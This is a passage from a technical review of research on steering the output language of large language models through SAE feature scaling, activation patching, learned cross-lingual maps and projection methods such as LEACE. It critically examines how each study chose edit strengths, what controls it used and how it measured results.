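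Chou and colleagues used a single offset for each feature, so they have no dose curve. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* does vary the strength, and it includes Hindi. The researchers found 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller relative of Raghav's model, using SAEs trained on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. They then added or subtracted a fraction of each feature's highest activation at every token, for all of a language's features at once. At a strength of 0.1, the Hindi features had these effects on perplexity:

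| Language of the text | Unedited | Hindi features suppressed | Hindi features activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 10 | 31 | 13 |
| Thai | 16 | 26 | 60 |
| Bulgarian | 21 | 35 | 61 |
| Turkish | 62 | 89 | 348 |
| English | 40 | 45 | 47 |

Suppressing Hindi features tripled perplexity on Hindi and raised it by 13% to 65% on the other 14 languages. Activating them barely affected Hindi by comparison but multiplied Turkish perplexity more than fivefold, so activation did more damage to other languages than suppression did. The asymmetry was even clearer for Italian. Activating Italian features raised perplexity by 202 on French, 114 on Spanish and 94 on Portuguese, whereas suppressing them raised it by at most 1.4 on any of the three.

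The same nominal strength can also have very different effects in different languages. At a strength of 0.1, suppressing the French features raised perplexity on French by 2.5, while suppressing the Turkish features raised it on Turkish by on the order of 1,000. Each language has a different number of features, with different maximum activations, so a strength that works for one language is a poor guide to the right strength for another.

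Spillover grew with strength. This is easiest to see in a separate experiment on features shared by all 15 languages. Suppressing these features at a strength of 0.2 raised English perplexity from 40.09 to 40.98, and suppressing them at 0.4 raised it to 44.06. Hindi perplexity rose from 9.92 to 10.19 and then to 11.23. Doubling the strength made the increase in perplexity 3.2 to 5.6 times as large, depending on the language.

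Perplexity didn't capture all the damage. The researchers also tested the model on XWinograd, a test of identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, in which guessing gets about half the answers right. Suppressing the Japanese features at 0.2 in every layer cut accuracy on the English questions from 81% to 52%. At half that strength, the same edit had raised English perplexity by only 1.0. When they limited the edit to layers 3 to 13, accuracy stayed at 81%. The harm therefore depended on editing the first and last few layers, or on the combined size of the edits across all layers.

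Soft scaling should affect other languages less than these figures suggest, because it changes only the tokens on which a Hindi feature is active. It would lose this advantage where a supposed Hindi feature is also active on other languages. The same study found this kind of overlap in a Japanese feature, which was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

With no prompt, Llama 3.2 1B wrote in the target language more often at higher strengths, but it also produced more incoherent text. Turning a language up is therefore useful only up to a limit, which varies between languages.

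### A dose curve with two explanations

Wang and Koehn plotted accuracy against steering strength, α. For each language, they combined its three most distinctive features into one vector v, and added α times v at the last prompt token in the last of Gemma-3-12B's 48 layers. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect with two possible answers, average accuracy across nine languages rose from 54.50% to 65.78%. They chose α for each language on 100 validation questions and measured accuracy on 400 others.

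When every language had the same α, the average validation gain peaked at about 8.6 points near α = 1.4 and then declined. The best α varied widely between languages. It was 0.8 for Vietnamese and 2.5 for Italian, the highest value tested.

On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the average gain peaked at about 0.2. The German score fell by 2.5 points at its chosen strength, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.25 to a gain of 3.00, so the edit may have had no effect. With α fixed at 0.6 for every language, Turkish lost 10.25 points and French gained 11.25.

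Wang and Koehn attribute the gains to stronger target-language features. There is a simpler explanation, which follows from where they put the edit. After the last layer, no attention or feed-forward block remains to read the change. The model only rescales the vector and compares it with a fixed vector for each possible next token. On a two-choice question, it prefers A to B when w·h is positive, where w depends only on the model's weights and the two letters. After the edit, it prefers A when

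$$w\cdot h + \alpha\,(w\cdot v) > 0$$

The second term is the same for every question in a given language, so the edit can only move the boundary between A and B by a fixed amount. That would help if the unedited model chose one letter too often, and an average of 54.5% on two-choice questions is easily compatible with such a bias. A larger α would eventually make the model favour the other letter, so accuracy would rise and then fall without any change in how well the model understood Swahili or Thai.

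The average gain on free-form maths problems, where the edit could directly change only the first token of the answer, was 0.6 points, which fits this explanation. The layer sweep is harder to interpret. Editing layer 6 gained 13.9 points on the XCOPA validation questions, compared with 13.4 for editing the last layer. An edit at layer 6 also affects later layers, so it might do more than shift the boundary, but a boundary shift could also explain the similar gain.

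Wang and Koehn compared seven vectors, but the results are inconclusive. Each row below gives the average accuracy with a different vector added. The task in PAWS-X is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Vector added | XNLI (%) | PAWS-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 54.8 |
| Three features, relative to the other languages | 49.8 | 62.6 |
| Three features, relative to English | 48.6 | 63.4 |
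| Full decoded vector, edited relative to the other languages | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| Full decoded vector, edited relative to English | 46.8 | 67.7 |
| The token's vector mapped to its English equivalent, without an SAE | 45.8 | 67.5 |
| Three raw dimensions of the residual stream | 45.8 | 55.2 |
| The token's own vector, so that the edit only scales it | 45.6 | 54.8 |

The last row is weak evidence that scaling does nothing, because uniform scaling at the last layer could hardly have had an effect. The model rescales the vector to a standard length immediately afterwards, which cancels it. A random vector of the same length would have been a better control, as would adjusting the preference for A or B on the validation questions.

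The formula for the three-feature vector passes the negated feature values through the decoder and then reverses the sign, so the vector also includes the negative of the decoder's bias. Part of every edit therefore does not depend on the chosen features. This may help explain why removing the top-ranked feature lowered XCOPA accuracy by only 0.25 points on average and raised it by 10.5 points in Estonian.

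### Is a gradual edit gentler?

The mathematics gives some reason to expect so. KL divergence is zero when an edit changes nothing, and it can't be negative, so for small edits it grows with the square of the edit's size c:

$$D(P \parallel Q) \approx k\,c^2$$

Here k depends on the prompt and the direction. The gap between the model's raw scores for two tokens, such as a Hindi word and an English one, changes roughly in proportion to c itself. Scaling a feature to 0.4 moves the vector 60% as far as zeroing the feature does, so it should give about 60% of the push away from Hindi with only 36% of the divergence on unrelated text. The perplexities for the shared features roughly fit this square law, which predicts that doubling the strength quadruples the increase in perplexity.

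The approximation fails once an edit is large, and zeroing a strong language feature may well be a large edit. A smaller edit may not change the language. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, an English word replaces a Hindi one only when its score becomes higher. In a single answer, scaling the feature by 0.7 or 0.4 might leave the Hindi intact, while scaling it by 0.1 might suddenly switch the answer to English. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would make these switches look like a smooth decline in Hindi.

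None of these experiments scales a language feature to values between 0 and 1, so they can't show at what value the output would stop being in Hindi or whether it would still be fluent at that point. They do show that the effect of zeroing a feature is a poor predictor of what happens at other values. In Gemma 3, zeroing alone would have singled out a feature that hurts translation in both directions.

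## What happens when activations from one language's run are pasted into another's?

Soft scaling needs someone to choose a factor. Activation patching takes its values from a second run of the model instead:

1. Run the model on the English prompt (the donor run) and store the residual stream vectors at the layers and tokens of interest.
2. Run it on the Hindi prompt (the recipient run) as far as the chosen layer.
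3. Overwrite the vector at the chosen token with the stored English one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of the unedited Hindi run.

Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer, because the layer at which the output starts to change shows when the relevant information had reached that token. A patch at one token leaves the Hindi activations in place at all the others, and attention in later layers can copy from them, so an early patch may have no effect.

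### Which token goes where?

Translations rarely line up token for token, so researchers usually patch only the last token of the prompt, as Qian and Scherrer do. Attention lets that token draw on everything before it. But it has to serve the same purpose in both prompts, so researchers write prompts that end identically, for instance with "Answer:".

Another option is to patch in the average activation from many English runs, so that the peculiarities of each text partly cancel. If those peculiarities are unrelated, averaging n runs shrinks them by a factor of √n, so 100 runs leave about a tenth. This reduces the donor's content but doesn't preserve the recipient's, because the average still overwrites whatever the Hindi run had stored at that token.

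### Changing the language but not the word

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used donor and recipient prompts that differed in both word and language, to see which of the two a patch changed. Each prompt contained five example translations, then a new word and an opening quotation mark, after which the model had to write the translation. In their example, the model has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the donor prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the recipient prompt. They ran 200 such pairs through Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and measured the probability of each possible answer.

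| Where the donor's vector went | Layers | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final quotation mark, one layer at a time | 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| Final quotation mark, one layer at a time | 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| Final quotation mark, one layer at a time | 17–31 | "book" in Italian |
| Last token of the word to translate, from the given layer onwards | 0–15 | "book" in Chinese |
| Last token of the word to translate, from the given layer onwards | 16–31 | "lemon" in Chinese |

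The second row is the most relevant to language steering. In layers 12 to 16, the vector at the quotation mark specified Italian but not yet "book". After the patch, the later layers retrieved "lemon" from the recipient's prompt, and the model output it in Italian. From layer 17, the vector contained both the language and the word's meaning, so the patch replaced both.

No patch at the quotation mark produced "book" in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues got that output by patching the word itself and leaving the quotation mark unpatched, so the model still had the instruction to write Chinese when it retrieved the concept.

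These results fit two different accounts. The model might store the concept separately from the language, or it might store "German book" as a single unit and have a German-to-Chinese route for translating it. To tell them apart, they averaged the vectors for one concept over five donor prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. If each vector is a shared concept part c plus a language part l, then

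$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(c + l_i) = c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} l_i$$

and the concept comes through intact. If the model stored "German book" and "Russian book" in unrelated forms, the average would be a muddle and translation should get worse. It got better. Averaging over different example words in a single language pair didn't help, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise. Five other models showed the same improvement, and the models could also write a dictionary-style definition from the averaged vector.

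This is good evidence that concept and language are partly separable. It shows that the model's representations of a word in different languages share a large part that later layers can use. It doesn't show that the language part is a single direction, or that removing it would leave the concept unchanged. The words were simple, picturable nouns, and Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test concepts specific to one language.

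The result also may not carry over to Raghav's plan. The layers in which only the language changed had a weaker effect in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, close relatives of the two models he wants to use, which suggests that those models work out language and concept closer to the same time. The language that changed was also the one the prompt *asked for*, whereas a feature that is active on Hindi text may represent the language the model is reading, which could be a different direction. The order isn't fixed either, since according to Dumas and colleagues, parallel work on factual recall found that the concept came before the language.

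### Correcting wrong answers with English activations

Llama 3.1 8B answers 80.3% of questions correctly in the English version of Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, but only 55.4% in the Hindi version. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's own English activations could correct its errors in other languages. They took questions that the model got right in English and wrong in another language, and patched the English vector into the other run at the same layer. They used Belebele in seven languages, XStoryCloze (choosing the right ending to a story) in Hindi and Spanish, and XCOPA in Italian and Thai. Every prompt ended with "Answer:" and a space, and the options had the same Latin letters in every language, so the two runs could be aligned.

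The most detailed results are for Italian on Belebele, where there were 148 wrong answers to repair. Patching the final space fixed few answers before layer 16, then more and more, until nearly all were right at the last layer. The last-layer result means little, because patching there simply makes the model output the English run's answer. Patching the colon just before the space worked best in the middle layers, and corrected 68.9% of the answers at layer 14. Its effect faded in late layers, presumably because the necessary information had already passed from the colon to the final space.

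Some of those corrections had nothing to do with the question. As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues patched in vectors from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. At layer 14, the matching question did better than the unrelated one by 41.2 percentage points, so the unrelated one must have corrected about 28% by itself. This gap better measures how much the English version's meaning helped. The gap was concentrated in a few middle layers in the other languages too.

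Ravisankar and colleagues patched only wrong answers, so their experiment couldn't detect whether the patch makes right answers wrong, but their counts allow a rough estimate. On Belebele, the model got 499 questions right in Hindi and 466 of those right in English as well, which leaves 33 that it got right only in Hindi. A final-layer patch reproduces the English answer, so applying it to all 900 questions would correct 257 answers and spoil about 33. A middle-layer patch would correct fewer, and how many it would spoil is unknown. The researchers also raise the possibility that English activations could erase local knowledge that the model has only in the other language.

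The study also can't show how the patch affects the language of an answer, because the model only had to choose a letter. If a patch would have switched a written answer from Hindi to English, the letter wouldn't show it.

### The same repair without a change of language

Patching can also correct answers when both runs are in Hindi. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged the phrases of Hindi and Malayalam maths problems. Both languages allow fairly free word order, so the rearranged problems were meant to keep their meaning, and the researchers screened them with a second model. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's accuracy still fell from 76.3% to 61.8% in Hindi and from 76.9% to 61.9% in Malayalam.

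They then chose 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that the model solved only in the original order, and patched activations from the original run into the reordered one. Since the two versions share nearly all their words, they could patch one type of phrase at a time. Patching layers 5 to 25 restored the most correct answers per patched token. The most useful phrases to patch were those that tie a quantity to a thing, such as "three cups of chicken feed". But these phrases also contain the numbers and are longer than most, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length, so it may unfairly favor them.

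The middle layers were again where a patch could correct an answer, even though the language did not change in this experiment. This makes it harder to attribute the Belebele corrections to English itself. In both studies, the model had interpreted the question correctly in the donor run, and a patch may work mainly because it carries over that better interpretation, whatever the language. Patching from a Spanish run that produced the right answer would be a simple test of this.

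### What else comes with the donor's vector

The distinctive side effect of a whole-vector patch is that it copies everything the donor run stored at a token, including information unrelated to language. Both cross-language studies contain examples. From layer 17, Dumas and colleagues couldn't transfer Italian without also transferring "book". In the Belebele control, patches from unrelated questions also transferred those questions' answer letters.

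Patching also carries over less obvious information. Dumas and colleagues also patched at the final quotation mark from meaningless donor prompts. Patches in layers 0 to 11 did no harm when the donor had random words and languages but the same layout. Removing the example translations from the donor made the right answer less likely from layer 4 onwards, and shuffling the donor's characters made it very unlikely. They conclude that the vector at the quotation mark contains a marker meaning roughly "the translation goes here", and that the recipient run needs it. If you patched from an English chat into a Hindi essay, you would replace this kind of information too, and the output could become incoherent for reasons unrelated to Hindi.

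None of these experiments measured style. It should travel in the same way, as formality did in the worked example.

Patching the whole vector probably changes too much. Copying only selected SAE features should avoid most of this, because content, position and style stay as they were unless the chosen features also encode them. No published experiment seems to have tried this between languages, so its effects can only be predicted, but it may change too little. With an English donor, patching the Hindi feature usually just switches it off. Adding English would require copying English features too, and the top English feature that Wong and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B was barely active. A feature patch also leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and Qian and Scherrer found that error to be at least half as long as a typical last-token vector in the same model.

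### Can a patch work through a route the model doesn't use?

There is an objection to patching along a single direction that has nothing to do with side effects. It is that the patch can succeed even if the model never used that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. Suppose that u and w are two directions at right angles:

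- Along u, the English and Hindi runs differ, but no later part of the model reads u.
- Along w, the two runs are the same, but a push along w would make the model write English.

Neither direction explains why the model writes Hindi in one run and English in the other. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, v = (u + w)/√2. If the donor exceeds the recipient by δ along u, the difference along v is δ/√2, and the patch adds

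$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\delta}{2}\,w$$

With δ = 10, the patch shifts the recipient's activation by 5 along w, a shift that neither run contained. The output switches to English, which makes v look like the model's language direction. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a "dormant" pathway.

They found what they consider real cases of this problem, including one in a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A trained direction in the hidden activations of a feed-forward block seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed very little. The problem is likely in such blocks because many directions in their hidden activations vanish when the block writes its output to the residual stream. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone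 to the problem, so it may be less of a concern for language steering, where most of the edits compared here are made in the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They accept that the examples were useful to the field.

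A more recent paper moves the argument to something measurable. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the puzzle that a trained direction often changes the output more than the entire vector does, even though the vector contains it. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up:

$$\text{effect of whole vector} \approx \text{effect of direction} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

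Part of a vector can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output the other way. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the answer had 3.0 times the effect of the whole vector just before the output, so the rest must have contributed about −2 times the whole vector's effect. The usual training method favors such directions because it rewards a bigger effect without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

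This is less of a risk for SAE directions, because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output. Some of the risk returns when someone searches tens of thousands of features for those with the largest effect, as Raghav plans to. Whole-vector patching is a useful check here. In the example with u and w, it would copy the difference along u, add nothing along w, and leave the output in Hindi. If patching one Hindi feature pushes a model further towards English than pasting in the full English vector at the same token, the feature's effect probably misrepresents how the model itself handles language.

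### Replacing the donor run with a learned map

Patching needs a donor run for every input. To patch a Hindi question, you need its English translation, and once you have that you could just ask in English. Long answers are harder still to patch, because each new Hindi token would need a matching English one and the two answers soon diverge. Whole-vector patching is therefore more practical for diagnosis than for controlling a deployed model.

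INCLINE, a method that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, predicts the English vector instead of recording it. They ran 500 pairs of translated sentences through the model and, at each layer, fitted a matrix W that turns the last-token vector of a Hindi sentence, say, into that of its English translation:

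$$W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{500} \lVert W h_i^{\text{Hindi}} - h_i^{\text{English}} \rVert^2$$

For a new question, INCLINE edits the last token of the prompt at every layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, W h$$

The strength α, chosen on validation data for each language and task, lies between −1 and 1. The method adds the predicted English vector and keeps the Hindi one, so it is closer to steering than to a true patch. In the test case, fitting the maps took 172 seconds, and the method increased the time to answer a question from 0.71 to 0.80 seconds. A new language pair needs its own maps.

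Five hundred sentences are too few to determine W in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, where W has nearly 17 million entries and the sentences supply only about 2 million equations. Infinitely many maps would fit them equally well, and the published solution relies on an inverse that doesn't exist without some correction. The usual choice in such cases is the map with the smallest entries, which can only produce mixtures of the 500 English vectors it was fitted to. These mixtures may capture what English prompts have in common, but they are unlikely to reproduce the details of a particular question as a real donor run would.

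The average score nevertheless rose on all nine benchmarks. Four of them had these results, with the maths problems run on a specialised model and the others on BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, a multilingual model:

| Task | Unedited (%) | INCLINE (%) | Question put through Google Translate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.96 | 79.92 | 76.63 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 61.62 | 65.22 | 73.31 |
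| MZsRE (short factual answers) | 39.96 | 43.22 | 73.56 |
| MGSM (maths problems) | 39.35 | 42.85 | 46.70 |

Translating the question into English did better than INCLINE on three of the four tasks, with a 30-point lead on facts. INCLINE doesn't need a translation system, but its predicted English vector is a poor substitute for actual English.

The gains may not come from moving towards English. On XStoryCloze, Hindi accuracy rose from 76.37% to 81.47% in BLOOMZ but only from 84.84% to 85.31% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama's average over seven languages rose by 5.4 points, but about 70% of that came from Indonesian, which went from 37.46% to 64.53%. Guessing would score 50%, so the unedited model probably failed to give a usable answer to many Indonesian questions. The edit may have fixed the form of its answers more than its understanding.

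Chinese is even harder to explain because its best α in BLOOMZ was negative, so accuracy rose when INCLINE *subtracted* the predicted English vector. If moving away from English helps in Chinese, better alignment with English can't be the reason for the gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best α depends on how closely a language is related to English. Another possible explanation, which Wang and Koehn's results also left open, is a shift in the model's preference for one answer option over the other. Such a shift could raise accuracy whether α is positive or negative.

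## What happens when a language direction is projected out?

Projection needs only a direction, not a donor run or an encoder. But it removes everything along that direction, so a badly chosen direction can do a lot of damage.

Language directions can come from an SAE, whose decoder has one direction for each feature, or from the differences between the average vectors of different languages. Zhao and colleagues computed these averages from 7,500 maths problems in English and their Google Translate versions in ten other languages. Eleven averages can differ along at most ten directions. The columns of the matrix U are either all ten or the few that account for most of the difference, and the number of columns is the rank of the projection.

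Each layer has its own U because a direction that separates languages at layer 10 may represent something else at layer 20. At an edited layer, the method subtracts λUUᵀh from each prompt token's vector h and passes the result to the next layer. It doesn't edit the vectors of generated tokens, but the edited prompt can still affect them through attention.

### From repeated probes to LEACE

Researchers used projection to hide information before they used it to steer languages. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trace it to iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 to hide protected attributes from linear classifiers. To hide language with INLP, you train a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's vectors) to tell Hindi from English, and project out the direction it uses. Then you train a new probe on what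 remains and repeat until the probes fail. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues added a behavioural test called amnesic probing, which removes a property this way and checks whether the model's output changes.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It guarantees that no linear probe trained on the edited vectors can get a lower average loss than one that ignores them. Of the linear edits that guarantee this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors.

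The guarantee holds because every language ends up with the same average vector. A linear probe scores a vector h as w·h + b, so its average score is also the same for every language. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score. The probe therefore can't do better than giving every vector that same score.

With two languages, LEACE moves the vector along the same line as projection and differs only in how far it goes:

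$$h' = h - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d$$

Here d points from one language's average to the other's, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vector vary together. In the earlier example, formality added 1.2 along the Hindi direction, and plain projection removed that too. If Hindi and formality vary independently in the texts, LEACE can use the second number to calculate how much of the first comes from formality. The formal Hindi token (6.2, 1.6) and the formal English token (1.2, 1.6) both become (3.7, 1.6), which preserves their formality.

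Both tokens also end up with a Hindi strength of 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe can't distinguish Hindi from English, but it isn't designed to remove Hindi, and the model may still write it. The guarantee requires the full edit. With any λ below 1, plain projection only shrinks the component, and a new probe can compensate by giving it more weight.

### Removing language to improve reasoning

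Zhao and colleagues wanted to help models solve problems in languages other than English. They suspected that information about a question's language interferes with reasoning about it, and that removing some of this information would help. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems (MGSM, 250 in each of 11 languages), XWinograd, and a translated test of general knowledge (M-MMLU).

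They removed part of the language component in the middle layers and amplified it in the upper ones, to keep the answer in the right language. Average accuracy rose in every model on every test, by 0.5 to 3.5 points on MGSM, 1.0 to 5.9 on XWinograd and 0.5 to 4.0 on M-MMLU. Response-language fidelity mostly stayed the same or rose. These are the MGSM averages for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fidelity before (%) | Fidelity after (%) |
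|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.36 | 58.51 | 90.33 | 91.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.82 | 70.76 | 79.75 | 84.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.15 | 85.42 | 27.24 | 27.27 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.11 | 58.51 | 90.98 | 92.18 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 69.64 | 71.16 | 55.96 | 56.04 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31 | 84.62 | 56.44 | 60.47 |

Stable fidelity is less informative for a model like Qwen3-8B, which stayed in the language of the question only about 27% of the time before the projection.

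Zhao and colleagues removed at most 40% of the language component in the middle layers (λ ≤ 0.4), although they call the edit "ablation". In the upper layers, λ went down to −0.4, which made the component up to 40% larger. The main results are therefore evidence for weakening a group of directions in the middle layers and strengthening them in the upper layers, but they provide little evidence about removing the directions completely.

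Stronger edits raised accuracy but reduced fidelity. In QwQ-32B, accuracy on Thai problems rose by more than 10 points at high strengths, while fidelity fell from 90% to below 40%. However, Zhao and colleagues seem to have measured accuracy with edits to the middle layers and fidelity with edits to the upper ones, so the two changes may not have happened in the same answers. Fidelity fell less in high-resource languages. In a separate test of where to edit, changing the lower and middle layers could improve accuracy with little loss of fidelity, while changing the upper layers reduced fidelity sharply.

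They also compared the edit with further training on Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy was 55.78% without any change, 59.02% with the edit and 60.33% after reinforcement learning. The edit nearly matched reinforcement learning, which is impressive for a method that changes no weights. Fine-tuning on worked solutions reduced accuracy to 49.09%, but this was a weak version of fine-tuning because the solutions came from a much larger model and were then machine-translated.

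The way Zhao and colleagues chose λ may have inflated the gains. They searched a grid of strengths "to find the best results" and don't mention using separate questions to choose. Punglia and colleagues inspected the released code and found that it picks the best pair of strengths for each language, giving accuracy twice the weight of fidelity, though they add that this may not be the exact version behind the published figures. If an edit made 5% of answers switch between right and wrong at random, the score on 250 questions would typically move by about 1.4 points, and the best of ten such independent edits would look about 2 points better than no edit. Real settings on a grid behave alike, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain on MGSM. The larger gains on XWinograd are harder to explain this way.

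### Does projection remove the language?

To check that they were removing language, Zhao and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions. After the projection, the clusters for different languages moved towards the English one, even in Qwen models, whose training data includes a lot of Chinese. But the plot can't show differences that remain in the other few thousand dimensions.

Punglia and colleagues looked for those differences in four models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. They first subtracted the vector for a problem in one language from the vector for the same problem in another, and measured how much of this difference v lay in the removed subspace:

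$$\rho = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}v\rVert^{2}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

On MGSM, the subspace spanned by the ten directions from Zhao and colleagues' method contained only 24.0% to 44.8% of the difference between translations at its lowest point, 51% to 67% of the way through the model. So more than half of the difference lies outside the subspace in the layers where the edit is meant to remove language.

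The language directions also weren't very specific to language. As a control, Punglia and colleagues took the ten directions along which the vectors varied most, without language labels. These captured 26.5% of the difference in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1, slightly more than the language directions (24.0% and 32.8%). Their own method, DiffPCA, subtracts each problem's average over its translations before looking for directions, to cancel out the problem's content. It captured more than the control in all four models, but no more than 46.2% at the low points. DiffPCA can use more than ten directions. With 100, it captured 74.0% in one layer of Qwen2.5, on problems from the same source as those used to find the directions, while 100 random directions captured 2.8%.

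They then removed the subspace completely (λ = 1) and trained linear probes to identify the language. They used two versions of this test:

- The frozen probe learned from unedited vectors and had to classify edited ones. With all ten language directions gone, its accuracy fell from 100% to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three of the models, at one middle layer in each. In R1-Distill it was still 94.6%. Guessing would give about 9%.
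- The retrained probe learned from edited vectors. Its accuracy stayed above 99.7% in every model, at every layer, rank and strength tested.

Language was therefore still easy to decode after the projection, but in most models the frozen probe no longer worked. Its failure isn't specific to removing the language directions. Removing the ten highest-variance directions also reduced its accuracy, to between 18.6% and 36.4% in the same three models, while removing ten random directions had no effect.

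The retrained probe is near-perfect because Punglia and colleagues estimated the directions on one set of maths problems and trained the probes on another. Eleven averages differ along at most ten directions, so removing all ten makes the averages equal, which is the condition for defeating a linear probe, but only for the texts that supplied the averages. In the second set, the averages must also differ in other directions. Any language edit, including LEACE, has the same weakness when it is fitted on one collection of texts and used on another.

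The model's later layers may be unable to use information that a retrained probe can still find after the projection. Like the frozen probe, they were trained on unedited vectors and can't adapt to the edit, so the retrained probe's result doesn't show that the projection failed. As Punglia and colleagues say, probes can't settle whether the surviving information affects the model's output, and testing that requires generating text with the edited model.

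### Correct answers in the wrong language

For this test, they ran 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, varying how they found the directions, how many they used, how strong the edit was, and whether they used plain projection or a more elaborate formula such as one based on LEACE. The standard edit removed 30% of the language component in layers 10–19 and amplified it by 30% in layers 20–27. Here are the unedited results, the version with the highest accuracy, and the version with the highest joint accuracy, averaged over 11 languages:

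| Edit | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half the standard energy | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, standard strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

"Energy" measures how much an edit changes the vectors. If it means squared size, as it usually does, half the energy corresponds to a λ of about 0.21 instead of 0.3. Neither edit in the table removes its directions completely.

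The ten-direction edit raised accuracy by 2.95 points but lowered joint accuracy by 8.80, so the unedited model was more likely to give a correct answer in Bengali. With the edit, nearly 12% of all answers were correct but in the wrong language or one that the detector couldn't identify, compared with 0.2% without it.

Punglia and colleagues suggest that such gains come from moving the model into a language in which it does better on the problems. Their averages don't directly support this, since 66.8% of the answers that stayed in the right language were correct, compared with 61.4% of those that didn't. The explanation could still be right, because the answers that switched may have come mostly from languages in which the model does badly anyway. Comparing the same problems with and without a switch would show whether it is.

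The gains may also come from more answers finishing within the token limit. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and without any edit, 78.8% of its Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali answers reached that limit. An answer that stops before the final number is usually wrong. Telugu and Bengali tend to need many more tokens than English for the same text, so an edit that made the model switch to English, or just write less, could raise accuracy without improving its reasoning. Punglia and colleagues point out this problem. In 112 of the 407 combinations of edit and language, the share of answers that hit the limit changed by more than 5 percentage points.

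The one-direction edit raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points, with almost no loss of fidelity. It was the simplest projection edit in the study, and versions with more directions or more elaborate formulas did no better. But Punglia and colleagues chose it as the best of 37 edits on the same questions they used to score it, a problem that also affects Zhao and colleagues' gains. Twelve of the 37 edits beat the unedited model on accuracy and only three on joint accuracy, so the 1.60-point gain needs to be confirmed on new questions.

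### The same gain from a different prompt

If edits raise accuracy by pushing the model towards English, an English prompt should do the same without any edit. Punglia and colleagues tested this by leaving each problem in its own language and replacing the eight worked examples before it, and the cue for the answer, with English or Chinese versions. This table gives the changes in percentage points over nine other languages:

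| Model | English: accuracy | English: fidelity | English: joint | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: fidelity | Chinese: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 | +3.42 | −95.45 | −58.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | +1.87 | −80.44 | −65.24 | −1.73 | −77.33 | −63.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | +1.42 | −72.36 | −53.29 | +0.36 | −50.89 | −37.87 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +1.07 | −22.49 | −6.71 | +2.58 | −31.09 | −9.47 |
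| GLM-Z1-9B | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 | −0.27 | −72.76 | −52.76 |

English examples raised accuracy in every case, usually by about as much as Zhao and colleagues' edit, and Chinese examples raised it in three of five cases. But most of the answers were in the wrong language, and joint accuracy always fell. An accuracy gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that an edit has separated reasoning from language. Also translating the problem into English raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points.

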